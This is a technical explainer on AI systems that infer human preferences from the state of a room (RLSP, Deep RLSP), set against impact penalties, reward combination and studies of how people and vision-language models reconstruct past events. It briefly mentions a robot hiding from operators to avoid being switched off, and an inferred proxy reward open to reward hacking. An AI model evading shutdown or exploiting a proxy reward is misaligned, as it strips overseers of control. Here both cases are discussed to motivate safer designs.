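The first pass goes backwards from time 0. It computes Alice's policy for the current weights, along with $F_t(s)$, the feature total she can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards:

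$$F_t(s) = f(s) + \sum_{a,\,s'} \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)\, F_{t+1}(s'), \qquad F_0(s) = f(s).$$

From this the algorithm gets

$$g_t(s,a) = f(s) + \mathbb{E}\big[F_{t+1}(s') \mid s, a\big] - F_t(s),$$

the difference between the features that follow action $a$ and those that follow her average action. Adding up $g$ along a path gives the IRL gradient for that path. As in maximum causal entropy IRL, the expectation keeps luck from counting as Alice's choice.

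The second pass goes forwards from time $-T$. It keeps $p_t(s)$, the probability that Alice is in state $s$ at time $t$, and $G_t(s)$, which adds up the gradients of all the pasts leading to $s$, each multiplied by its probability:

$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} p_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a),$$

$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \big[p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s)\big].$$

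$G$ starts at zero, and the gradient is $G_0(s_0)/p_0(s_0)$. In a room with 100 states and no randomness, each pass over 20 steps takes about 10,000 small updates.

### The prior on the weights

In the one-choice example, the probability of an intact vase keeps rising as $v$ grows, so the most likely value of $v$ is infinite. Shah and colleagues avoid such results with a Gaussian prior, which makes large weights less plausible. The algorithm adds the gradient of the log prior at each step, which pulls the weights towards the centre of the prior.

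The width of the prior can determine what the robot does. With a prior centred on zero, the best estimate of $v$ is about 0.6 if the standard deviation is 1, and about 2.2 if it is 3. An estimate of 0.6 is smaller than the penalty for the detour, so a robot that simply maximised the inferred reward would walk through the vase, even though the evidence suggests that Alice cares about it. With more evidence, the robot would go round even under the narrower prior. If Alice had passed the vase five times, deciding afresh each time, that prior would give an estimate of 1.7.

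RLSP returns only the best set of weights, so the cautious planners described earlier can't use it directly. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples weights from the posterior. It was slower and noisier in their first experiments, and they did not pursue it. They suggest that it could support risk-averse planning or help the robot decide what to ask Alice.

### What the robot has to know already

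The robot can infer this much from one state only because it already knows the environment's dynamics, including which actions Alice could have taken. For example, it knows that a broken vase stays broken and that a train moves along its track without her help.

The method also needs a short list of sensible features. If the reward could be any function of the state, the robot could explain the room perfectly by supposing that Alice values exactly this state and nothing else. Lindner and Shah expect the same failure from a neural network that learns its own features from the RLSP gradient, since a single state contains too little information to pick out the right ones.

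Finally, the robot needs the horizon $T$ (how long Alice has been acting) and either her starting state or a probability distribution over it. Shah and colleagues supplied all of this by hand and acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic.

### Five gridworlds

If Alice has optimised the room, the inferred reward will probably rate its present state as the best one, and a robot that maximised this reward would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore gave their robot a task as well. Each gridworld has a specified reward that leaves out part of what Alice wants, and the robot maximises

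$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, w_{\text{spec}},$$

where $w_{\text{Alice}}$ comes from RLSP and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the task.

They compared it with three other robots. The first followed the specified reward literally. The second also paid a penalty for any change in the features of $s_0$. The third used relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define as a penalty for putting states out of reach:

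$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

$s_t$ is the present state, and $s'_t$ is a baseline, here the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. $R(x; y)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $x$ to $y$. In the version Shah and colleagues used, it is 1 if the robot can be sure of eventually reaching $y$ and 0 if it can never reach $y$. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

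| Gridworld | Literal reward | Penalty on deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
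| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with a vase, every method except the literal one takes the robot safely to the purple door. RLSP also gives carpets a small positive weight, because most routes Alice could have taken cross a carpet.

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty breaks it immediately, because a broken train stays where it was. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, which keeps changing, because a preference about position wouldn't help explain $s_0$. It does infer that Alice wants the train intact.

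In the apple world, the specified reward is zero, and two apples lie in a basket that was empty when Alice started. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, so the robot picks more. Neither penalty can make the robot pick apples, because a penalty only gives it reasons not to act.

In the battery world, Alice wants the robot to cause a side effect by using up a battery to keep her train running. The train stops after ten steps without a fresh battery, and one of her two batteries is already gone. The specified reward includes the running train in the easy version, but only the purple door in the hard version. Both penalties apply to using up the last battery, so in the hard version the train stops. The RLSP robot picks up the battery, waits at the door and leaves only to deliver it to the train. It correctly infers that Alice likes the train running, but it also wrongly infers that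 she dislikes having batteries, since either preference would explain why one is missing. The mistake does no harm here, but it could if the robot found batteries that she was saving for something else.

Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to show what the algorithm can do, and they tuned $\lambda$ for every method. The table therefore shows that the inference can work when its assumptions hold, but not how often they would hold in a real house.

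### The vase that was out of Alice's way

In the last gridworld, Alice starts in the bottom left corner, and the vase is far from her shortest route to her goal but on the robot's route. No sensible path would have taken her through the vase, so its survival is no evidence about her wishes. RLSP therefore gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walks through the vase. Both penalties prevent the robot from breaking it because they don't depend on where Alice has been.

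The robot did better when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a uniform prior over Alice's starting state instead of telling the robot where she started. If she had started at the purple door, the shortest way to her goal would have taken her through the vase. The intact vase is therefore some evidence that she was careful, and the robot goes around it. This corresponds to the likelihood ratio in the earlier example rising from 1 to 1.5.

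This repair works because the robot gives some probability to events that did not happen. If Alice did start in the corner, the vase was never at risk, and the robot's conclusion is right only by accident. The prior is easier to defend over a long period, because she will probably have crossed the room from many directions.

In the ordinary room, uncertainty about the start has the opposite effect. RLSP infers a weaker dislike of broken vases, because from many of the possible starting points, Alice would not have gone near the vase anyway. Uncertainty also removes most of the spurious liking for carpets, since the robot considers many routes that do not cross one. In the apple world, the weight on apples shrinks because some may have started in the basket. The robot still behaved well in all five worlds, so the exact choice of this prior may not matter much, at least in worlds this small.

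### The wrong horizon

The horizon matters more. If the robot thinks Alice has taken only one or two steps, almost any goal could explain them, so the robot learns little about her reward.

If the robot overestimates how long Alice has been there, the effect depends on the preference being inferred. The longer the vase seems to have survived, the stronger the evidence that Alice cares about it, so the robot becomes more confident that it should not break the vase. With a ratio of 3.5 per pass, five imagined passes give about 560 to 1. The robot's inference is overconfident, but the error makes it more careful with the vase.

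The same error leads the robot to the wrong conclusion about the apples. Suppose that Alice takes an apple at half of her opportunities if she wants apples, and at a tenth if she doesn't. Two apples after four opportunities favour the hypothesis that she wants them by about 8 to 1. If the robot believes that she had 20 opportunities, the same two apples count against it by about 1,600 to 1, because someone who wanted apples would have collected far more. In the battery world, a horizon of 100 steps implies that Alice waited until the 98th step to replace the battery. No reward explains that well, and the robot performs worse.

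When RLSP assumed the wrong horizon, its performance in the gridworlds fell gradually towards that of the specified reward alone. Shah and colleagues are less confident about real life, where people make long plans and a robot may see only part of one. RLSP also treats the observed state as the end of Alice's plan, so a robot that arrives the day before she moves house might conclude that she likes having her living room full of boxes.

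### The difference from an impact penalty

Relative reachability is an impact penalty, which discourages a robot from making large changes, whether or not anyone minds them. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that a robot with such a penalty might buy coffee instead of making it, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker.

Krakovna and colleagues partly answer this with the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. If the reward for the omelette is large enough, it outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, whereas the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works when the specified reward includes the wanted effect, as in the easy battery world. In the hard version, the specified reward leaves out the train, so no reward outweighs the penalty.

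Relative reachability can also penalize each new breakage less than the last. Krakovna and colleagues introduced it because an earlier measure gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. But if a robot can reach every part of a room and each vase is either whole or broken, breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25 and the third 0.125, so the first adds about as much as all the others put together. A robot that had already broken one vase would have much less reason to protect the rest.

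The choice of baseline can also cause problems. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. A robot that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt to keep it from being eaten. In another, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to be smashed. The robot avoids both problems if it compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and follows both cases forward.

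Krakovna and colleagues expect RLSP to interfere as the sushi robot does, since it learns from the starting state. The toy train is some evidence against this. RLSP is meant to preserve only what Alice seems to have brought about or protected, not everything in $s_0$. A robot with an accurate model of the belt would not treat a dish on it as a sign that she wants the dish to stay there. But this defence depends on knowing the dynamics. If the robot's model wrongly treated the belt as stationary, it might well infer that somebody had put the dish there to be left alone. Their other criticism, that RLSP relies on features of the state, is harder to answer, because relative reachability needs no list of features.

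Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise relative reachability. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action $a$ for changing how well the robot could pursue a set of other goals:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of type $i$ that the robot can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The other goals need not resemble anything Alice wants. In the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues tested, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. This seems to work because many goals depend on the same things. For instance, wedging a crate into a corner makes it harder to do anything that involves moving the crate.

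The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, a robot that expected its operators to switch it off could hide from them without penalty, because staying on would only increase its ability.

Someone still has to decide how much the penalty should count. Turner and colleagues divide it by the robot's total ability to pursue the other goals and multiply the result by $\lambda$. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 but ends the episode, which reduces every other ability to zero, so the net reward is $1 - \lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the robot never finished its task. When it was small, side effects returned in at least one of the worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the system is running and guarantees a long-run limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur. Someone then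 sets a target rate instead of guessing $\lambda$, but still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

Rohin Shah, the RLSP paper's first author, has suggested three criteria for an impact penalty. It should prevent catastrophe whatever reward the system is given. At least one permitted reward should lead the system to do what we want. And the penalty's design should not depend on what people care about. He doubts that existing penalties can meet all three, because a weak penalty allows some catastrophes and a strong one blocks useful work.

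RLSP gives up neutrality about values by trying to infer which changes Alice minds, which lets the robot replace a battery or pick apples. It also isn't guaranteed to prevent catastrophe, and Shah does not propose it as a substitute for a penalty that would. The two could be useful together, because in the far-away vase example the penalty protected the vase when Alice's past behaviour gave no information about it.

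### When the room and the request disagree

The reward that RLSP infers tends to favour leaving the world as it is, which Shah calls a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. But people usually ask a robot to do something because they want the world to change. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy it and may conflict with her request to do so.

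One problem is that the inferred reward combines what Alice was trying to do with what she wanted to avoid. Suppose Alice has walked to the black door, taking care to avoid the vase. RLSP might infer a weight of −2 for breaking the vase and +1 for each step spent at the black door. She then tells the robot to go to the purple door, and this instruction adds a reward of $\lambda$ for each step spent there. If $\lambda$ is below 1, a robot with plenty of time will stand at the black door, because the inferred reward still includes Alice's earlier goal. If $\lambda$ is above 2 and the detour round the vase takes one extra step, the robot will break the vase to arrive sooner. Only values between 1 and 2 give the right behaviour, and the limits would be different in a new room.

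Shah and colleagues also tried putting the specified reward into the prior, so that the robot starts by assuming Alice's weights are close to the ones she specified and then updates on the state. This prior is wrong from the start because Alice's request predictably differs from the preferences that shaped the room, although the method looks more principled than adding the two rewards. The two methods performed about equally well, with some evidence that addition was more robust. Addition also works when the two rewards use different features.

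They propose to fix this by splitting the inferred reward into a task ("go to the black door") and background conditions ("don't break vases"), and passing on only the background conditions. They call these conditions the frame, after the frame problem, an old problem in artificial intelligence about how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged. In the example, any positive $\lambda$ below 2 would work if the black door were removed from the inferred reward.

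Observing one person do a single task isn't enough to make this split. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest looking at several people, or at one person whose tasks change over time. If some visitors walk to the black door, others walk to the window and all of them avoid the vase, then reaching the door or the window is probably a task, and avoiding the vase is probably part of the frame. The people would need reasonably varied aims, because a goal they all shared would be mistaken for part of the frame. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe the split as future work and have not tested it.

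The robot could also point out the conflict and ask Alice what she wants, which Shah and colleagues consider a possible alternative to combining the rewards. Shah's dissertation treats what the robot learns from the state as a prior that it keeps updating as it interacts with her. This would also reduce the risk that the robot infers that Alice likes apples and picks them when she has asked it to do something else.

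### Combining two rewards that may both be wrong

Multiplying likelihoods, as the robot did with Alice's separate proxies, can fail when the observation models are wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) give an example in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, where Alice says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Inferring her reward from what she says strongly favors toast, while inferring it from what she eats strongly favors cake, so at least one of the two methods relies on a bad assumption.

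Suppose the first method assigns its evidence a likelihood of 0.99 if Alice prefers toast and 0.01 if she prefers cake, and the second does the reverse. Both assign 0.15 if she prefers pasta. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives 0.0099 for toast, 0.0099 for cake and 0.0225 for pasta. With equal priors, the robot becomes 53% sure that Alice wants pasta, even though neither method gave pasta the highest likelihood.

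Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain in such a case. Like IRD, their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, assumes that each reward produces good behaviour in the environment it came from, but the two rewards can be for different tasks. The method simulates the behaviour each reward leads to, mixes the two sets of paths in a random proportion and runs IRL on the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions gives a range of rewards that lead to behaviour between that of the two originals. On average, following any of these rewards earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two originals.

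They tested this in a small kitchen, where a robot can irreversibly turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. The robot used a version of attainable utility preservation that counts only losses and applies the penalty to each action as it comes up, so it can begin a plan and pause before a step that would prevent something Alice may want. If one reward favours cake and the other toast, it should make dough, which both need, and then wait. Multitask IRD did this more reliably than the simpler methods when one reward was much stronger than the other, though it sometimes did nothing.

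The method can also rely too heavily on the two rewards it combines. Suppose each reward gives 3 to its top-rated food and 1 to pasta. If both top ratings are wrong, Alice may want only pasta, and the robot should keep the flour. Under this method, the robot makes dough anyway, because neither reward on its own would lead to pasta. With a variant that mixes individual weights from the two rewards, the robot keeps the flour, but it has less of the certainty it needs to act.

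One of the kitchen tests used a reward inferred by RLSP. The kitchen already contained a cake, and RLSP gave cakes a weight of about 0.1 and everything else almost no weight. The test combined this reward with a written one that also favoured cake, and nearly every method produced another cake. Because the two rewards agreed, the test didn't show what would happen if the inferred reward favoured cake and the written one favoured toast.

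## Sampling possible pasts in larger problems

RLSP keeps a running total for every state the world could be in, so it works only when the states can be listed. A small gridworld may have a few hundred. If a walking robot's state consists of ten joint angles and speeds, each measured to one part in a hundred, there are $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ states, and real angles and speeds are continuous. Simulating Alice from some starting point and keeping only the runs that end in the observed state doesn't help much, because in a large world almost no runs end there.

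Lindner and Shah's algorithm, Deep RLSP, avoids this waste by simulating backwards from the observed state. Every past it generates then ends in that state, and 200 sampled pasts can replace the full sum.

### How Deep RLSP works

The algorithm builds each past one step at a time, using

$$p(\text{past} \mid s_0, w) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi^{-1}(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, w)\; \mathcal{T}^{-1}(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1}, w).$$

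The inverse policy $\pi^{-1}$ gives the probability of each action Alice may have just taken, given where she is now. The inverse dynamics $\mathcal{T}^{-1}$ give the state she was in before that action. If she is standing at the purple door, she may well have just stepped east, in which case she was one cell to the west before that. The algorithm then repeats the calculation from that cell.

Neural networks learn both inverses from simulated behaviour, where the earlier state and the action are known. Many actions could have led to the same state, so the inverse policy outputs a mixture of five bell curves over actions instead of a single action.

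After simulating backwards, the algorithm simulates forwards from the starting points it has reached, with Alice following the current estimate of her reward. The gradient is the difference in features:

$$\nabla_w \ln p(s_0 \mid w) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\big[f(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\big[f(\tau')\big].$$

The backward paths $\tau$ show what Alice must have done, and the forward paths $\tau'$ show what she would do if the current weights were right. When the two agree, the weights stop changing.

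The earlier example with the vase and two possible starting points shows that this gives the same answer as exact RLSP. Suppose the robot's current estimate is that Alice doesn't care about the vase. No backward path breaks the vase, because it is intact in the observed state. About 21% of the backward paths lead to the starting point from which the vase was in her way, and forward simulations from there break it 73% of the time. The forward paths therefore break it with probability $0.21 \times 0.73 \approx 0.15$, and the difference between the forward and backward paths, 0.15, is the exact gradient.

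Lindner and Shah leave out the term that kept luck from counting as Alice's choice, on the grounds that it averages to zero. It averages to zero over all possible outcomes, but the backward paths contain only the outcomes that led to the observed state. If Alice had won a gamble with a 1% chance of winning, a robot that arrived afterwards would treat the win as something she had arranged. The omission matters little in their experiments, where the physics is almost deterministic.

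Deep RLSP also has to learn its features. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to represent each state as 30 numbers and to reconstruct the state from them. It trains these networks on random behaviour before using the observed state. The reward is a weighted sum of the 30 numbers.

The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy for the current reward weights.
2. Train the inverse policy on that policy's behaviour.
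3. Simulate $T$ steps backwards from the observed state, then $T$ steps forwards from the starting points.
4. Shift the weights by the difference in features.

The horizon $T$ starts at 1 and grows by one whenever the gradient becomes small, or after ten updates at the latest, until it reaches 10. Lindner and Shah found this gradual growth crucial, since it is much easier to make short paths agree than long ones. Horizons of up to 30 gave worse results. Each backward step starts from the previous step's prediction, so errors compound, and the imagined pasts became visibly less plausible after about ten steps.

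In exact RLSP, $T$ is how long Alice has been acting, and a wrong value can reverse the robot's conclusion. In Deep RLSP, $T$ only sets how far back the algorithm looks. But unlike exact RLSP, Deep RLSP doesn't use what the robot knows about where she started. Lindner and Shah give the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport. Her flight must have been different if she started in New York rather than Tokyo, but the learned inverses can't use this information. Likewise, the 21% figure in the vase example depends on her being equally likely to have started on either side. A learned inverse would replace it with whatever share its training data implied.

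Without a known starting state, the algorithm could also infer that Alice began in the observed state and did nothing, but this didn't happen in the experiments. Giving more weight to pasts that began near a known starting state made little overall difference to the scores.

### Running, hopping and balancing

Lindner and Shah first tested Deep RLSP in the same gridworlds, with the original handwritten features. Given a single state, it behaved correctly wherever exact RLSP had. To combine the inferred reward with the specified one, they raised $\lambda$ from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew that the specified reward alone led to bad behaviour. A robot in a real house would not have that information.

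They then tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a pendulum that has to stay upright, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP 1, 10 or 50 states sampled from the expert's behaviour. A state here includes each joint's speed as well as its position, so it contains more information than a photograph.

They compared the results with a much simpler method that ignores the past. It averages the features of the observed states and rewards the robot for having features like them. With one state, the weights are

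$$w = \frac{f(s_0)}{\lVert f(s_0) \rVert}.$$

The other comparison was with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL had more information because it also received the expert's action and the next state. The table gives the average true reward over three runs, for 1, 10 and 50 states in that order.

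| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Features like the observed state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
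| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

Given one state, Deep RLSP reached 43% of the expert's score at running backwards, while the simple method reached 93%. The simple method also had the higher average in most of the other running and hopping tests, though the differences were often small compared with the variation between runs. Using 50 states instead of 10 did not reliably help either method.

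The standard errors of the pendulum averages are almost as large as the averages themselves, which suggests that one run in three balanced the pendulum and the other two failed. The pendulum falls so quickly under random actions that the inverse dynamics model never learned what a balanced one looks like, so Lindner and Shah added runs by an expert to the training data.

Deep RLSP's hopper scores are low partly because a fall ends the run. Its hopper did hop but tended to fall forwards, whereas GAIL's stood still or toppled slowly and so collected reward for longer. When a fall reduced the reward instead of ending the run, Deep RLSP scored higher than GAIL.

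### When the past matters

Running is easy to infer without reasoning about the past because the observed state already shows what the expert wanted. A cheetah in the middle of a backward run is moving backwards fast. Since the reward is $w \cdot f(s)$, the simple method gives a higher reward for exaggerating the observed features than for copying them exactly, which helps here because the goal is to run fast.

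The battery gridworld is different because Alice has already used up one of her two batteries when the robot observes the state. The simple method rewards the robot for having the remaining battery, which implies that batteries should not be used up. The robot has to infer Alice's past actions to learn that she used the other battery to keep the train running. In the apple world, the simple method also rewards the robot for standing where it began, so the robot neglects the farthest tree.

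The outcome can also depend on how the features are defined. In the room with the vase, the relevant feature counts broken vases. Its value is zero in the observed state, so the simple method gives it no weight and the robot breaks the vase. Lindner and Shah note that the method would probably have worked if the feature had counted unbroken vases. Deep RLSP avoids this problem because it compares the intact vase with what an indifferent Alice would have left.

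Learning two further cheetah skills, balancing on the front leg while creeping forwards and moving in big leaps, also required reasoning about the past. A separate algorithm had discovered both skills without any reward. Because neither skill has a true reward to score against, Lindner and Shah judged the results by watching videos. Only Deep RLSP and GAIL produced anything like the original skills.

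From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance on one leg fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. It needed more states to learn to leap. With one state it hopped erratically, with 10 it made slightly bigger jumps, and with 50 it came close to the original behaviour. This is probably because low joint speeds in a balancing pose rule out a flip, whereas a cheetah in mid-air at high speed could be doing many things. From one transition, GAIL learned to balance on the front leg and head, but with more data its behaviour no longer looked like balancing.

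The simple method may have failed here because exaggeration doesn't help a balancing cheetah. Leaning twice as far makes it fall.

For these skills, Lindner and Shah showed the policy that Deep RLSP had trained while inferring the reward. When they trained a new policy on the inferred reward for much longer, it performed significantly worse, with erratic jumps, falls and forward flips. The inferred reward could guide a little optimisation but not a lot. It was itself a proxy reward, with the same risk of reward hacking as one that Alice writes by hand.

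### Reconstructing events from crumbs

People also seem to reconstruct the past when they interpret a scene. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 adults 23 pictures of a small room seen from above. Each room had goals in three corners, up to three doors, sometimes interior walls, and a pile of cookie crumbs that somebody had dropped. Participants judged which corner the person had been heading for and, when there was more than one door, which door the person had used.

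The researchers' model computes the probability of each door $d$ and goal $g$ from the scene $s$:

$$P(d, g \mid s) \propto P(d, g) \sum_{\tau} P(s \mid \tau)\, P(\tau \mid d, g).$$

This is the sum over paths from RLSP with one addition, $P(s \mid \tau)$, which is the probability that a path leaves this trace. The person is equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along the way, so this probability is $1/|\tau|$ for a path of length $|\tau|$ that crosses the crumbs, and zero for a path that doesn't. Suppose the only sensible route to one corner has 5 cells, the only sensible route to another has 10, and both cross the crumbs. If the two corners were equally likely beforehand, the nearer one is now twice as likely.

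The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with people's average judgements, and were uncertain for the same pictures that people were unsure about. A statistical model that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, reached 0.49, even though the researchers had trained it on people's answers.

In a second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. Their paths were on average about 17,000 times more probable under the model than under a model of random wandering. The doors and goals in these drawings also predicted the answers in the first experiment, with a correlation of 0.89. This is fairly direct evidence that when people infer a goal, they think about what happened, though the two experiments used different people.

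In a third experiment, participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been in the room. The correlation fell to 0.76, with a confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.91. Participants had the most trouble when one-person and two-person explanations were both plausible. RLSP and Deep RLSP both assume that one person shaped the state, so they don't have to infer the number of people.

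The instructions in the first experiment said that everybody walks straight to a single goal and is equally likely to use any door, so participants were in effect given the observation model along with the pictures. The study shows that people can reason well from such a model, but it did not test how well they would choose one in a real kitchen.

### Inferring a goal from a snapshot

To compute its predictions, the crumb model simulated paths from the doors and discarded those that missed the crumbs. This took more than 300,000 paths per goal in a room of 49 cells. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, found a way to get similar results from 10 paths. In their problem, the observer sees one snapshot of a person between an unknown starting point and an unknown goal.

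Their method uses techniques from computer graphics. To draw a realistic scene, a program has to add up the light that reaches the camera after bouncing off many surfaces. Most rays from the lamps never reach the camera, so graphics programs save computation by tracing rays backwards from the camera. Chandra and colleagues treat a person's path like a ray of light, with the starting point as the lamp and the snapshot as the camera.

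Each sample has two halves. One runs forwards from the snapshot to the goal under consideration, and the other runs backwards into the past. Every sample therefore passes through the observed position.

- **Likely predecessors.** If Alice would step into her present cell with probability 0.8 from the west and 0.2 from the east, the program tries the western cell more often. It then reweights the paths so that this choice doesn't bias the total.
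- **Random stopping.** At each step back, the program flips a weighted coin to decide whether to treat the current cell as her starting point or go back further. It corrects for the chance of each result, so paths can have any length without the program running for ever.
- **Meeting in the middle.** Suppose Alice set out from one of a few red houses in a large city. Backward paths may never find one, and forward paths from the houses will rarely reach her. The program stores some forward paths and joins a backward path to one of them where they meet.

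The program also plans only from the cells it visits, so adding irrelevant rooms to the building doesn't make the inference much slower.

Chandra and colleagues tested this on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, someone is walking towards one of three gems. In the second, locked doors block the gems, so a person standing by a green key may want whatever is behind the green door. In the third, a fire alarm interrupted someone who was spelling a word with six lettered blocks, and the observer has to infer the word and which blocks the person had touched.

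The next table compares 10 forward samples with 10 samples from the new method. It gives the average total variation distance from the new method's answer with 1,000 samples. A distance of 0 means two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

| Problem | Forward sampling | Bidirectional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Gems, two possible doors | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Gems, any starting point | 0.159 | 0.054 |
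| Gems behind locked doors, no key yet | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Lettered blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

The reduction from 300,000 samples to 10 overstates the gain in the simplest room, where even 10 forward samples come close. It is also a reduction in samples, not computing time. The advantage is much clearer in the harder problems. With the blocks, forward sampling sometimes failed to produce any usable path in 1,000 attempts. But 10 samples are not really enough there, because the error of 0.358 is still large.

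Judgements from 200 participants correlated strongly with the method's answers in all three kinds of problem. Chandra and colleagues suggest that people may reason in a similar way, because they too answer quickly in situations they have never seen. Similar answers can't establish that the reasoning is similar, and the researchers propose tracking people's eyes to test this.

The method removes two of RLSP's assumptions. It doesn't need a fixed horizon, because it sums over pasts of every length. It also doesn't treat the observed state as the end of Alice's plan. A robot that finds her living room full of boxes could consider that she is halfway through moving house, if moving house is on its list of possible goals. But if the robot knows how long she has been acting, it should use that information.

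The method's main restriction is its list of goals, because it calculates a probability for each one separately. In these tests, each goal was a single gem or word, whereas RLSP infers weights on many features at once, including things to avoid, such as broken vases. Chandra and colleagues think sampling goals as well as paths could extend their method to larger sets of goals. It would then give a posterior over many goals, which a cautious planner could use.

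### How well current models read the past

All of these methods start from a clean description of the state. A household robot would start from camera images, and vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, are the obvious tool for interpreting them. In an early test, *Whodunnit?*, the task was to infer which of two people had done something in a house, given pictures, sounds or both. GPT-4V was nearly as accurate as people overall, but its answers on individual trials were only very weakly correlated with theirs. A model that simulated the possible events matched people's answers much better.

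Newer models do well when the events are simple and the traces are clear. For *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 scenes in which someone sat down, touched something, moved an object, or spilled or wiped up a liquid. They gave the models ordinary, thermal and ultraviolet images taken 30 seconds later. GPT-5 named the right action in 88.4% of cases and got the action, object and material all right in 78.3%. Gemini 3 Pro got all three right in 76.1%.

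The extra cameras matter because an ordinary photograph of an empty chair fits almost any recent past. Bacca and colleagues also had an image generator redraw the earlier scene, and measured how much the main object's position overlapped with its true position. The overlap was 0.41 with the ordinary image alone and 0.74 with all three images and a structured description of the event. *See the past* (2025), a forerunner that used only ordinary and thermal images, had found that models struggle to interpret heat traces without such a description.

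Heat can also be used to estimate when a surface was touched, because it fades at a known rate. Bacca and colleagues assume that a touched surface starts at 34°C in a room at 28°C and that the difference shrinks by a factor of $e^{-0.03t}$ after $t$ seconds. Under these assumptions, a surface 2.4°C warmer than the room was touched about 30 seconds ago. In their tests, this calculation gave about 27, 56 and 114 seconds for true delays of 30, 60 and 120 seconds. A robot can therefore use an unstable trace to estimate roughly how far back to look, which RLSP needs and Alice's intact vase can't reveal. But the trace becomes less informative as it fades. The overlap in the redrawn scenes fell from 0.89 after 5 seconds to 0.51 after three minutes.

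Models do much worse on everyday scenes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, wrote 522 questions about what a picture or video implies but does not show. People answered 93.1% correctly, while the best of the 25 models in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was first, with 55.4%, on the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which helped build the benchmark. The reviewers kept only questions on which they all agreed, so people were bound to do well, but that can't explain most of the nearly 40-point gap.

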